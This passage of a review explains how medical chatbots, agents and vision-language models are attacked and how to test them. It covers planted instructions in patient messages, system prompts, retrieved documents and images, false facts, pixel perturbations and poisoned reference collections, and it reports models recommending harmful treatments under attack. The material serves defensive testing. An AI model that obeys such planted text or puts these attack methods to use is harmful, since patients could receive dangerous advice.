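Moradi and Samwald also tried adversarial training as a remedy. They first attacked four biomedical versions of BERT on five tasks, including question answering and sorting sentences from research abstracts. Character-level attacks lowered scores by 21 points on average and word-level attacks by 18.9. They then retrained the models from the same starting point on a mixture of ordinary and attacked examples, keeping the original labels.

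Scores on attacked text rose by 11.3 points on average. Training on both kinds of attack worked best, with a gain of about 13 points. For example, BioBERT's score for classifying relations between diseases and treatments rose from 70.7 to 86.5 on attacked text. Scores on ordinary text also rose, by 2.4 points on average, whereas hardening an image classifier usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images somewhat.

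Training on adversarial examples does not reliably improve accuracy on ordinary text. When Morris and colleagues trained on TextFooler's examples, this accuracy fell, but it did not fall when they used examples from their stricter version of TextFooler. Araujo and colleagues used adversarial training to restore the F1 for disease names under synonym attack from 0.35 to 0.81. In the sentence-similarity task, though, training on swapped letters cut one model's correlation on ordinary text from 0.83 to 0.62.

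Invalid examples may explain some of this. A model trained on the "severe" heart attack example with its old label learns to treat "acute" and "severe" as interchangeable. Clinicians should check the replacement list before anyone trains on it. The tester should then run the attack from scratch on the retrained model, as with the blurring filter for pathology images.

### How large language models cope

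Ordinary typos now seem to do little harm to large commercial models. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) added typos to questions about drug labels, and the scores of GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model did not change. Open models can be more fragile. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models on general text and found that performance dropped noticeably in both large and small ones.

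In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) altered the text much more heavily. They misspelled words, replaced them with sound-alikes such as "decease" for "disease", or deleted up to half of them. In 56% of 270 results the score rose or fell by less than 5%, and in 5.6% it dropped below half its original value. The 270 results count each experiment three or four times, once per measure, so they are weaker evidence than they appear. Deletions lowered scores most, but they also remove information, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable.

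Rewording is a bigger problem than spelling. Alkaeed and colleagues tested their checked rewordings on 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Depending on the model and dataset, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of questions, the model answered at least one version correctly and another incorrectly. The second range matters more if an attacker can try ten wordings, although it includes some questions that the model got wrong in their original wording. Rephrasing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones had the largest effects, while expanding abbreviations had less effect. Medical training did not consistently help.

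A low flip rate can mislead when accuracy is also low, because a model that is always wrong has no correct answers to flip. The model with the 15% figure answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Confidence scores also gave little warning of errors. One model's reported confidence averaged 90%, but only 40% of its answers were correct.

Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can also make it less stable. Storing Llama 3.1 8B's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 raised its share of flipped answers from 12% to 20% on one dataset but did not change it on the other. Zecevic and colleagues ran their polyp tool in 4-bit form, as a hospital with limited hardware might, so a tester should attack the compressed version that the hospital will use.

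Clinicians also respond to wording, but apparently less than language models do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared the two on cases where the patient's gender or the writing style changed but the clinical content did not. The models changed their treatment recommendations more often.

None of these studies of large language models used a search like TextFooler's to find the most damaging wording, so their figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The studies also do not cover the strongest models of late 2026. A tester can begin with ten clinician-approved rewordings per document and count the document as a failure if any rewording turns a correct output into a wrong one.

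## Testing medical chatbots against planted instructions and false facts

An attacker can usually mislead a chatbot more easily by adding a few sentences to a note than by rewording it, because anything in a language model's input can change its answer. The added text may be an instruction, such as an order to recommend a product, or a false statement, such as an invented guideline. A test needs both kinds, because a filter that looks for instructions will miss false statements.

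### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Markers in a chatbot's input separate the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*) from the user's question and any documents. The software splits the input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and the model calculates each new token of its answer from the whole sequence, using the same weights throughout.

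Training makes a model tend to give more weight to the developer's part of the text, but no rule in the software enforces this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to the lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and outside data, which share one text. Database software can avoid a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that it never runs a patient's name as a command, but language models have no equivalent separation.

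A chatbot that ignored every instruction in a document would also fail, because a good summary of a discharge letter must pass on an instruction to stop a drug before surgery. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) therefore describes the problem as one of authority. The author of a web page may decide what the page contains, but has no right to change the task a user gave the software.

Attackers have four main routes into the input:

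- altering the user's message on its way to the model, for example with a malicious browser extension
- changing the system prompt, which requires control of the application
- planting text in a document that the application looks up, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG)
- writing text that ends up in a patient's record, such as a portal message or a referral letter

For the last two, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes, the attacker only has to place content where the software will read it. Records now also reach chatbots without passing through a hospital. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

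### Altered queries: the Asan Medical Center study

The best-known test of the first route is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, which a South Korean team including researchers from Asan Medical Center published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025. The team wrote 12 scenarios, each with planted text that promoted a harmful treatment. The text promoted red ginseng in five scenarios, for example to patients with cancer or rectal bleeding, and the opioid oxycodone in four, for complaints such as a cough or toothache. The other three involved a dangerous combination with an antidepressant, and thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy.

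Every dialogue had six turns. The simulated patient described a complaint and asked for treatment, and a program added the planted text to the patient's message at turn 3. An attack succeeded if the model made the unsafe recommendation at turn 4. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice at turn 6. For the most dangerous recommendations, the planted text cited invented studies or guidelines. For most of the others, it used the patient's details to make the advice sound plausible.

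The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), both with and without the planted text. This gave 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the attacked dialogues, while the models made unsafe recommendations in four of the controls. The three repeats of a scenario are not independent, so the sample is effectively smaller than 108, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

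At turn 6, the harmful advice was still present in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues. It persisted in 31 of 36 with Gemini and 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini, but in only 14 of 36 with Claude. In the opioid scenarios, harmful advice persisted in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues, but inappropriate opioid advice also appeared in 10 of 36 controls by turn 6, so the planted text accounts for only part of the 18.

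The totals by harm level do not match the study's list of scenarios. Each scenario should produce nine attacked dialogues, from three runs on each of three models.

| Harm level | Scenarios listed | Dialogues this implies | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 | 27 of 27 |
| High | 4 | 36 | 42 of 45 |
| Extremely high | 5 | 45 | 33 of 36 |

The last two results appear to be swapped. Claude's three refusals to recommend thalidomide belong to the extremely high harm level, and the other three failed attacks were in opioid scenarios that the study describes as high-risk. The correct figures would then be 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 (91.7%) for high harm. The conclusion stays the same, but the correction would change the study's headline figure of 91.7% for extremely high harm.

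In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models. This time, code simulating a compromised browser added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in all five runs each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the 15 control runs produced the recommendation.

Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate. If the true rate is p, five independent runs all succeed with probability p⁵. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of p at which p⁵ = 0.025, or about 0.48. A result of 5 of 5 is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 48% to 100%. For 4 of 5, the interval is about 28% to 99%, so the experiment can't show that Claude was more resistant than the other two.

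The attack also assumes a lot of access. Malicious code that can rewrite a patient's message in the browser can often rewrite the reply on the screen too, so the attacker could display the thalidomide advice without involving the model. The advantage of manipulating the model is that it will then answer the patient's follow-up questions in line with the false advice. The study is good evidence of how these models respond to hostile text in the user's own message, but weaker evidence of how they respond to hostile text in documents, which far more people can plant.

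### Hostile system prompts and real patient notes

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested the second route, in which whoever controls the application adds hostile instructions to the system prompt. The researchers used discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. GPT-4 shortened the notes, and each model then gave advice on 200 of them, once with normal instructions and once with the hostile ones. The table shows how often the models made each recommendation before and after the attack.

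| Recommendation | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 100% → 4% | 88% → 6% | 99.5% → 2.5% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% → 81% | 1% → 61% | 3% → 86% |
| Ultrasound | 21% → 80% | 43% → 94% | 40% → 98% |
| CT | 49% → 90% | 64% → 90% | 80% → 98% |
| X-ray | 32% → 63% | 60% → 90% | 74% → 96% |
| MRI | 25% → 89% | 30% → 94% | 36% → 96% |

The drug combination was ibuprofen and the blood thinner warfarin, which together can cause serious bleeding. With 200 notes, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 61% is 54% to 68%, much narrower than five runs could give.

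PMC-Llama 13B, an older medical model, seemed the most resistant. It recommended the dangerous combination in only 11% of cases, which the researchers attribute to the model following all instructions poorly. A low attack success rate is therefore reassuring only if the model also performs its normal tasks well.

The models also differed widely without any attack, recommending the vaccine for between 8% and 100% of the same patients. A tester who saw only the attacked answers could mistake a model's normal behavior for the effect of an attack.

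When asked to tell normal answers from manipulated ones, GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate. Random guessing between two options should score about 50%, so either the scoring was unusual or GPT-4 almost always chose the wrong label. Rewording the input with GPT-4o reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o by 33 percentage points on average, but by only 6 on Llama 3.3.

These results show what a dishonest supplier, or an intruder with access to the system prompt, could do. They do not show that the models confused data with instructions, because developers expect a model to follow its system prompt. Clinicians may not notice the tampering. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 225 physicians in which hostile instructions to the model raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%. A hospital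 should ask who can edit the system prompt and whether the product logs every change.

### Retrieved documents and the MPIB benchmark

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compares planted text in the user's question with planted text in a retrieved document. The benchmark first appeared in February 2026 and contains 9,697 cases, most of which are not attacks. It has 2,734 ordinary medical questions and 5,737 borderline ones, which check whether a model remains useful. Of the attacks, 644 put the planted text in the user's question and 582 put it in a retrieved document. Some of these documents invent a citation or play down an emergency, and others slightly raise a dose or imitate an urgent hospital policy.

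The benchmark focuses on clinical harm because obeying an attacker is not the same as harming a patient. For example, a planted document might give a dose ten times too high and also include an instruction to answer in one line without warnings.

| The chatbot's answer | Did it follow the planted text? | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| The correct dose in one line | Yes, in format only | Little or none |
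| The false dose, with polite warnings | Yes, in content only | Severe |
| The correct dose, with a note that the document looks wrong | No | None |
| A refusal to answer during an emergency | No | Possibly severe, through delay |

Testers who only count obeyed instructions could score the first two answers as equally bad and the last two as equally good. A defence might then improve the count by stopping the chatbot from obeying when obedience is harmless, while the chatbot still gives dangerous answers.

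A second language model, the *judge*, grades each answer in MPIB from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of answers graded 2 or higher, which could at least mislead. Its *clinical harm event rate* is the share graded 3 or 4. Both rates measure harm, so a tester who also wants to know how often the model followed the planted instructions must record that separately.

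On 13 open models without added defences, 64% to 99% of direct attacks led to serious harm by this measure, compared with 2% to 64% of attacks through retrieved documents. The distinction between moderate and serious harm mattered most for retrieved documents. With Qwen 2.5 72B, 53% of those attacks produced an answer graded 2 or higher, but only 8% produced an answer graded 3 or higher.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. Lee and colleagues count an unreadable verdict as the worst possible harm, and 27% of the verdicts were unreadable. Their figures imply that for Llama 3.1 70B under direct attack, the judge rated 23 of 67 answers as seriously harmful and gave no readable verdict on 35. Together these give the reported rate of 86.6%. Excluding the unreadable verdicts lowers it to 71.9%. The rate was 20.9% with a second judge and zero with a third.

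Lee and colleagues also had two physicians grade 300 answers. The physicians agreed with each other on whether the harm was serious in 97.3% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how often the judge agreed with them.

In July 2026 the team ran a small check on two newer commercial models. Direct attacks still led to serious harm in 63% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 70% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none of the 64 retrieved attacks did on either model. With only 64 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The judge classed about 80% of the answers to retrieved attacks as refusals, but it also graded 41% to 55% of all answers as at least moderately harmful. Some answers must have counted as both, which is a good reason for clinicians to read them.

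MPIB puts the planted document straight into the model's input, so it measures how often an attack succeeds once a search has returned that document. The overall risk is this rate multiplied by the chance that the search returns the document. Lee and colleagues tested retrieval with sets of ten documents, and the planted one consistently ranked in the top three. A real collection may hold thousands of competing documents, so a tester should measure retrieval on the actual product.

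### False facts without instructions

A false statement can mislead a model even without a planted instruction. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. They counted a *hallucination* whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across six models.

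A cautionary instruction in the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best-performing model, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the model's randomness to zero made no significant difference, so random sampling alone did not explain the errors. Broader instructions to behave safely may achieve less. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes a test of 16 models in which such instructions brought only limited and inconsistent improvements. That test also covered fairness and privacy, while Omar and colleagues targeted one type of error.

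Models seem more likely to accept false statements that look like clinical text. In a later experiment, Omar and colleagues added a false recommendation to real discharge notes. In one example from Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that discharge notes fooled models more often than social media posts did. Mount Sinai says the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center and Reuters both give 20 models.

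Repeating a false detail does not necessarily change a medical decision. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether false statements change models' answers to 10,932 multiple-choice questions. They asked each question normally, then again with one false sentence supporting a wrong option. Across 11 versions of commercial and open models, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the initially correct answers, 51.5% became wrong, mostly because the models switched to the option the false sentence supported.

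False claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, changed 69.5% of the correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on the original questions, scoring 83.5%, but it lost 65.0% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and lost 36.1%.

When the researchers included a true sentence supporting the correct option and false sentences supporting all the others, the models lost only 18.7% of their correct answers. A real record often contains evidence on both sides, so the test with a single false sentence is closer to a worst case.

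As with synonym attacks, the text added in the benchmark may sometimes change the correct answer. Clinical reviewers judged that the original answer remained correct in 84.3% of 89 sampled items, so some apparent failures may be reasonable answers. Zhou and colleagues also had a panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers review the answers the chatbots gave when misled, and the panel found potential for serious harm in 38.2%.

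The models had answered the same questions correctly moments before, so lack of knowledge does not explain these failures. *When Helpfulness Backfires* also found that models often fulfilled illogical requests about medicines even when they had the knowledge to identify the error. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will handle a note containing false information.

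### Agents that work in health records

The test environment in *PhysicianBench* (2026) lets agents read notes and laboratory results and create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. A sentence planted in an old note could therefore lead an agent to order a medication.

There seems to be no published attack on an agent with these powers in a working hospital record system. Outside medicine, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites attack success rates above 60% in tests where agents used several tools, and 50% to 80% for agents that write software. Those rates may not carry over to medicine, but they give little reason to expect medical agents to be safe.

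*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) is the closest medical test. It studied systems in which several language-model agents discuss a case before deciding, which might be expected to catch a planted error. The attacker added one passage to the end of a patient's record to promote a wrong answer. Some passages gave orders, while others read like an ordinary clinical opinion. The table shows how often a correct answer changed to the attacker's choice, averaged over eight kinds of passage.

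| System | With Qwen3.8-27B | With Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents, which assigns one agent or a team depending on the case | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| MedAgents, a panel of specialists that discusses every case | 21.7% | Not reported |

Discussion helped little because every agent read the same planted text, and a second opinion is useful only if it comes from someone who has not read it. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five clean cases and almost two-thirds of attacked ones.

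Sakib and colleagues then asked the models, as a separate task, to compare the planted text with the patient's symptoms and test results. The models rejected the text in 84% to 89% of the cases where they had previously followed it. Sakib and colleagues built a system-level defence on this result.

They also let an attacker see each answer and rewrite the passage up to five times. On 100 cases with Qwen and no defence, this attacker succeeded 54% to 84% of the time, depending on the system and the starting passage. A test with a fixed set of passages will therefore understate what an attacker can do by revising them.

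The records in these experiments came from exam questions and public benchmarks, and the agents could not place orders. Real records are longer and spread over many notes, which might weaken the effect of a planted sentence or make it harder to notice. The experiments also used open models, and none of the medical studies here covers the strongest commercial models of late 2026, so a hospital that uses one will have to run its own test.

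### How to run the test

The procedure below works for a chatbot or an agent. The numbers are suggestions, not official standards.

1. **Choose the route.** Use the threat model to decide who can write text that the product reads. Plant the text in that place, such as a portal message or a web page, and let the product find it. Report separately how often the product retrieved the text and how often it then gave a harmful answer.
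2. **Write the scenarios with clinicians.** Aim for at least 30, and define the correct answer and the unsafe one before running anything. Include planted instructions, false guidelines and false details about the patient.
3. **Run three controls.** The first is the same conversation with nothing planted. The second has harmless text of the same length in the same place, which shows whether any extra text disrupts the product. The third has a true and useful note. In Sakib's experiments, a true note raised one system's accuracy from 89% to 98%, so a product that ignored all notes would resist attack at a real cost to patients.
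4. **Repeat each scenario.** The same input can produce different answers. Sixty runs of one scenario without an unsafe answer suggest, with about 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%. When calculating an interval for the overall rate, treat the scenario as the unit, because ten runs of one scenario tell you less than one run of ten scenarios.
5. **Continue the conversation.** Ask whether the advice is safe, then ask for follow-up instructions. Record whether the product corrects itself or defends the false advice.
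6. **Let the attacker adapt.** Allow a stated number of rewrites after each failure, and report the results for the first attempt and the best attempt separately.
7. **Have clinicians grade the answers.** Two clinicians who do not know which conversations were attacked should grade each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They should record whether the answer followed the planted text, how much harm it could do, and whether it refused or gave a warning.
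8. **Record the version.** Note the date, the model's exact name and the system prompt, and repeat the test after any of them changes.

A language model can help grade a large test, but clinicians should first check its grades on a sample from the same product. The tester should report unreadable verdicts separately instead of counting them as harmful or safe.

Testing an agent also requires a test copy of the record system with invented or anonymised patients. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a suitable set-up with 300 physician-written tasks and 100 anonymised patient profiles. Testers can plant text in one patient's notes and compare the agent's orders with those from a run without the planted text. They should count every wrong order, referral and message, even if the agent's final summary looks correct.

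That server acknowledges new orders without saving them, which keeps the runs separate but prevents testers from detecting attacks that work in stages. For example, an agent might copy a false allergy into a new note, and a second agent might rely on that note a week later. To catch this, testers need a server that saves changes, and they should reset it after each complete sequence.

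## Testing models that read images and text together

An attacker can also plant text in an image. If a label on a scan contains an instruction, a vision-language model may read and follow it. Another method is to alter pixels to mislead the part of the model that processes images, so a test should include both.

### How a model reads writing in an image

A network called the *image encoder* turns a picture into features, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. Developers often train encoders on pictures with captions, so an encoder can learn to produce similar features for a photograph of the word "carcinoma" and for the same word as text. When the word is written on an image of tissue, both the writing and the tissue then affect the answer.

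It is still unclear whether encoders register a word's meaning or mainly the look of its letters, a question Wang and Ma examine in *Textural or Textual*. In *Coupled or Independent?*, Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026) found evidence for meaning when they added short diagnostic phrases to photographs of skin lesions. Blurring or compressing a photograph changed its features almost as much as adding a phrase did, but only the phrases moved the features towards the phrase's meaning. On a scale where zero means no such movement, the phrases scored 0.37, blurring and compression 0.02, and harmless text of the same size, position, contrast and length 0.04.

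Letter size matters because many encoders shrink every image, often to 224 pixels square. Paul and colleagues found that the effect rose sharply once the shrunken letters were 6 to 10 pixels high. In one photograph, the letters were 2.6 pixels high when the software shrank the whole picture, but 9.1 pixels high when it first cropped the picture to the lesion. Text that a person can read easily may be too small for the encoder, and a test can fail for that reason alone.

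Adding text to an image requires no gradients, unlike most pixel perturbations. Anyone who can edit the file or put a label in front of the camera can do it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that this method takes little computing power and works particularly well on large models, perhaps because they read text better. But added text is easier to detect than most pixel perturbations. A text detector used by Paul and colleagues caught 83% of the attacked photographs at a setting meant to flag 5% of clean ones.

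### Instructions hidden in cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on 18 images of confirmed cancers. There were three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanoma, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They asked the models to describe each image, and planted an instruction to report the organ as healthy in the user's message, in the image itself, or in an earlier image in the same conversation.

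| Model | Lesions missed without the instruction | Lesions missed with it | Share of detected lesions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |

The last column divides the increase in the share of lesions missed by the share that the model found without the instruction. This assumes that the attack never helped a model find a lesion it had missed. Clusmann and colleagues define attack success as the increase alone, which gives 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core. Reka Core looks more resistant by that measure because it found fewer lesions without the instruction.

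The paper gives a total of 594 attacks, but its counts for the four models add up to 509. Attack success ranged from 32% on ultrasound and endoscopy images to 61% on microscope slides, though these differences are also uncertain because there were only 18 images.

Faint or tiny text was about as harmful as large, clear text for GPT-4o and Reka Core. With faint text, the share of missed lesions fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two Claude models may have been unable to read the faint text, so the result does not show that they would resist an instruction they could read.

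The researchers also tried two defences. One reminded the model to behave ethically, and the other used a second copy of the model to check the first one's answer and look for malicious content. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved significantly. With the reminder, attacks on it succeeded in 15 of 54 cases (27.8%), down from 35 (64.8%).

The comparison images had blank space where the attacked images had writing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction's meaning from the effect of having any text.

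Planted text can also produce false alarms. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 600 brain MRI studies. When the images contained a visible planted radiology report, every model reported a tumour in every healthy brain. With text too faint for people to notice, the median false-alarm rate was 84%, compared with about 41% on clean images. Defensive instructions in the prompt lowered the 84% rate only to 67%.

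Writing on an image can mislead a model even when nobody intends an attack. Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to note how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues showed three models 42 slides with a correct label, a false label or no label. All three models scored 0% with false labels and 84% to 100% with correct ones, which was far above their average without labels. Telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference.

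The team also checked slides at five German pathology departments. On average, 18% had pen marks, and about two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text. Following a label is often reasonable, because it usually records a pathologist's finding. But a test on marked slides may measure how well a model reads handwriting instead of tissue.

### False read-outs in surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested newer models on 100 video clips of operations and colonoscopies, most of them 30 seconds long. The tasks included detecting bleeding, spotting a needle or sponge in the abdomen, and rating the surgeon's skill. They added a box in the corner of the video that looked like another program's output. The box gave a wrong answer, such as a status line reporting no bleeding, but contained no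 instructions to the model.

The table shows accuracy by how long the box was on screen.

| Model | No box | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

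When the box stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell by 0.54 for Qwen 2.5-VL and 0.52 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study nevertheless calls o4-mini-high the most vulnerable model because its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.24, a smaller drop of 0.41. Qwen's figures exclude the 7% of its outputs that its own filters blocked.

At 25 frames per second, a single frame passes too quickly for a surgeon to read, but it still lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.31. Video software often passes only a sample of frames to the model, so the effect of one frame probably depends on whether it is in the sample. A tester should find out how the product chooses its frames.

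Zhang and colleagues also disguised the false statement as an equipment reading in ten clips with visible bleeding. The accuracy of o4-mini-high was 0.50 with both the disguised text and the obvious box. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.93 with the disguised text and 0.77 with the box.

In the study's main scenario, the attacker controls the connection between the camera and the model, and so might be able to replace the whole video instead. The study is therefore stronger evidence of how much text can outweigh pictures than of how a real attack would happen.

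To see where the errors began, the researchers asked the models to assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The attack made these intermediate answers less accurate too. For o4-mini-high, accuracy on flow fell from 73% to 37%, the same as for its final verdict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the false text disrupts how a model perceives the scene rather than only overriding its final decision.

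That conclusion is uncertain. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, warn that a model's written reasoning often sounds plausible but does not reflect how it reached its answer. The false text could have determined the verdict, and the model could then have written its description of the blood to fit. Asking for reasoning was also an unreliable defence, as it raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered that of o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%.

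### Pixel changes aimed at the image encoder

MedFocusLeak, the attack described in *When Background Matters*, changes only the background of a scan and adds no readable text. A program first marks the area that matters for the diagnosis. The attacker then selects the ten largest square patches of background and uses PGD to change their pixels by up to 16 grey levels. These changes aim to make the patches' features resemble those of a second picture, which starts as a false diagnosis written on a white background. They also shift the model's *attention*, the weight it gives to each part of the image, from the lesion to the background. The attacker computes the changes on four public encoders and relies on them transferring to the target model.

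A language model scored how much each target model's findings changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.79 for InternVL, an open model, and about 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's average ranged from 0.46 to 0.51 across X-rays, skin images, mammograms and MRI. The paper labels GPT-5's ultrasound results "predicted", so they may be estimates rather than measurements.

These scores compare the model's answer for the attacked image with its answer for the original image. They are not error rates, because the original answer may already have been wrong. Tests on ordinary classification of 100 chest X-rays are easier to interpret. In those tests, the attack made one medical model give the wrong label more than 90% of the time.

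Three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, rated 30 attacked images of each type on five-point scales. The average scores were 3.94 for how misleading the text was and 3.5 for image quality. On the quality scale, 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable, and 5 means the image looks identical to the original. The score of 3.5 suggests that the interns often noticed the changes, although the paper calls them imperceptible.

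A tester can crop an attacked image to the lesion, which removes the altered background, and ask the question again. But cropping can make writing on the lesion more harmful by enlarging it. Paul and colleagues tested a system in which one program looks up similar skin images and a language model then gives a diagnosis. With writing on the lesion, the search result and the diagnosis were both wrong in 55% of cases when the program cropped the photograph first, compared with 35% when it searched with the whole photograph. With writing at the edge, both were wrong in at most 9% of cases either way.

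### Attacking the image, the text or both

Whether attacking both inputs does more damage than attacking one depends on how the system combines them. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) trained three small classifiers to decide whether a patient was healthy from two chest X-rays and the radiology report, in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*. One merged the features of both inputs. Another used a trained final layer to weigh the separate answers from the X-rays and the report, and the third added their scores. The table gives F1 out of 100.

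| What the attacker changed | Merged features | Trained final layer | Added scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| X-rays, with PGD | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 |
| Report, with synonyms | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 |
| Both | 12.5 | 31.3 | 0.7 |

Attacking both the X-rays and the report lowered the performance of all three classifiers the most. For the classifier with merged features, the combined attack lowered performance by 82 points, far more than the two separate attacks added together. For the classifier with the trained final layer, attacking the X-rays as well as the report made almost no difference, probably because that classifier relied mainly on the report.

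Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining images and text makes a model more robust. This seems true only when the attacker can't change the input that matters most. Attacking the X-rays reduced the image-only model's F1 score to zero, so the unaltered report kept the combined model's score high under the same attack.

The text results also overstate the danger. The report includes the radiologist's conclusion, which nearly gives away the answer. Some replacement words were also nonsense, such as "unmortgaged" in one attacked report, apparently as a synonym for "clear".

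Chat models that look up reference cases can also receive false images and text together. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedThreatRAG, a framework for attacking models that search a collection of X-rays and reports before answering a question. The attacker adds artificial X-rays, reports with reversed findings, or pairs in which the image and the report contradict each other. The table gives the F1 of LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical vision-language model, on two datasets. The poisoning level was 35% in the last three rows.

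| Reference collection | IU X-ray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 88.4 |
| Clean | 79.0 | 91.5 |
| False images | 67.2 | 84.2 |
| False text | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| Both | 51.4 | 74.9 |

On IU X-ray, false text caused most of the harm and made the model perform worse than it did with no collection. On MIMIC-CXR, false images and false text each did limited harm, but together they lowered performance by 16.5 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Testers therefore can't predict the combined effect from separate tests.

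Zuo and colleagues conclude that even one planted item can steer an answer, but they report results for poisoning levels of 15% and 35%. Few outsiders could poison that much of a hospital's reference collection, so a more realistic test would start with a single planted pair and record whether the search returns it.

### How to run the test

A test can start with about 100 images that show a lesion and 100 that don't, all free of writing, including pen marks and printed findings. Both groups are needed because planted text can make a model miss disease or report disease that isn't there. With 100 images, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about ten percentage points. The tester then makes several versions of each image. The table covers images with a lesion.

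| Version | What a missed lesion would suggest |
|---|---|
| Original | The model can't see the lesion |
| Harmless text with the same size, position, contrast and length as the attack | Any text in that place disrupts the model |
| False statement that the organ is healthy | False text outweighs the image |
| Instruction to report a healthy organ | The model follows instructions in images |
| Pixel perturbation without writing | The image encoder is vulnerable |
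| The same perturbation with its values shuffled | Ordinary noise is enough to mislead the model |

Suppose a model misses 22 of 100 lesions in the original images, 25 when harmless text is added, and 89 when the attacker's instruction is added instead. If the lesions missed in each version include all those missed in the version before, the model missed 22 without any added text, another three because text was present, and the other 64 because of what the instruction said. Someone who tested only the images with the instruction would attribute all 89 misses to the attack.

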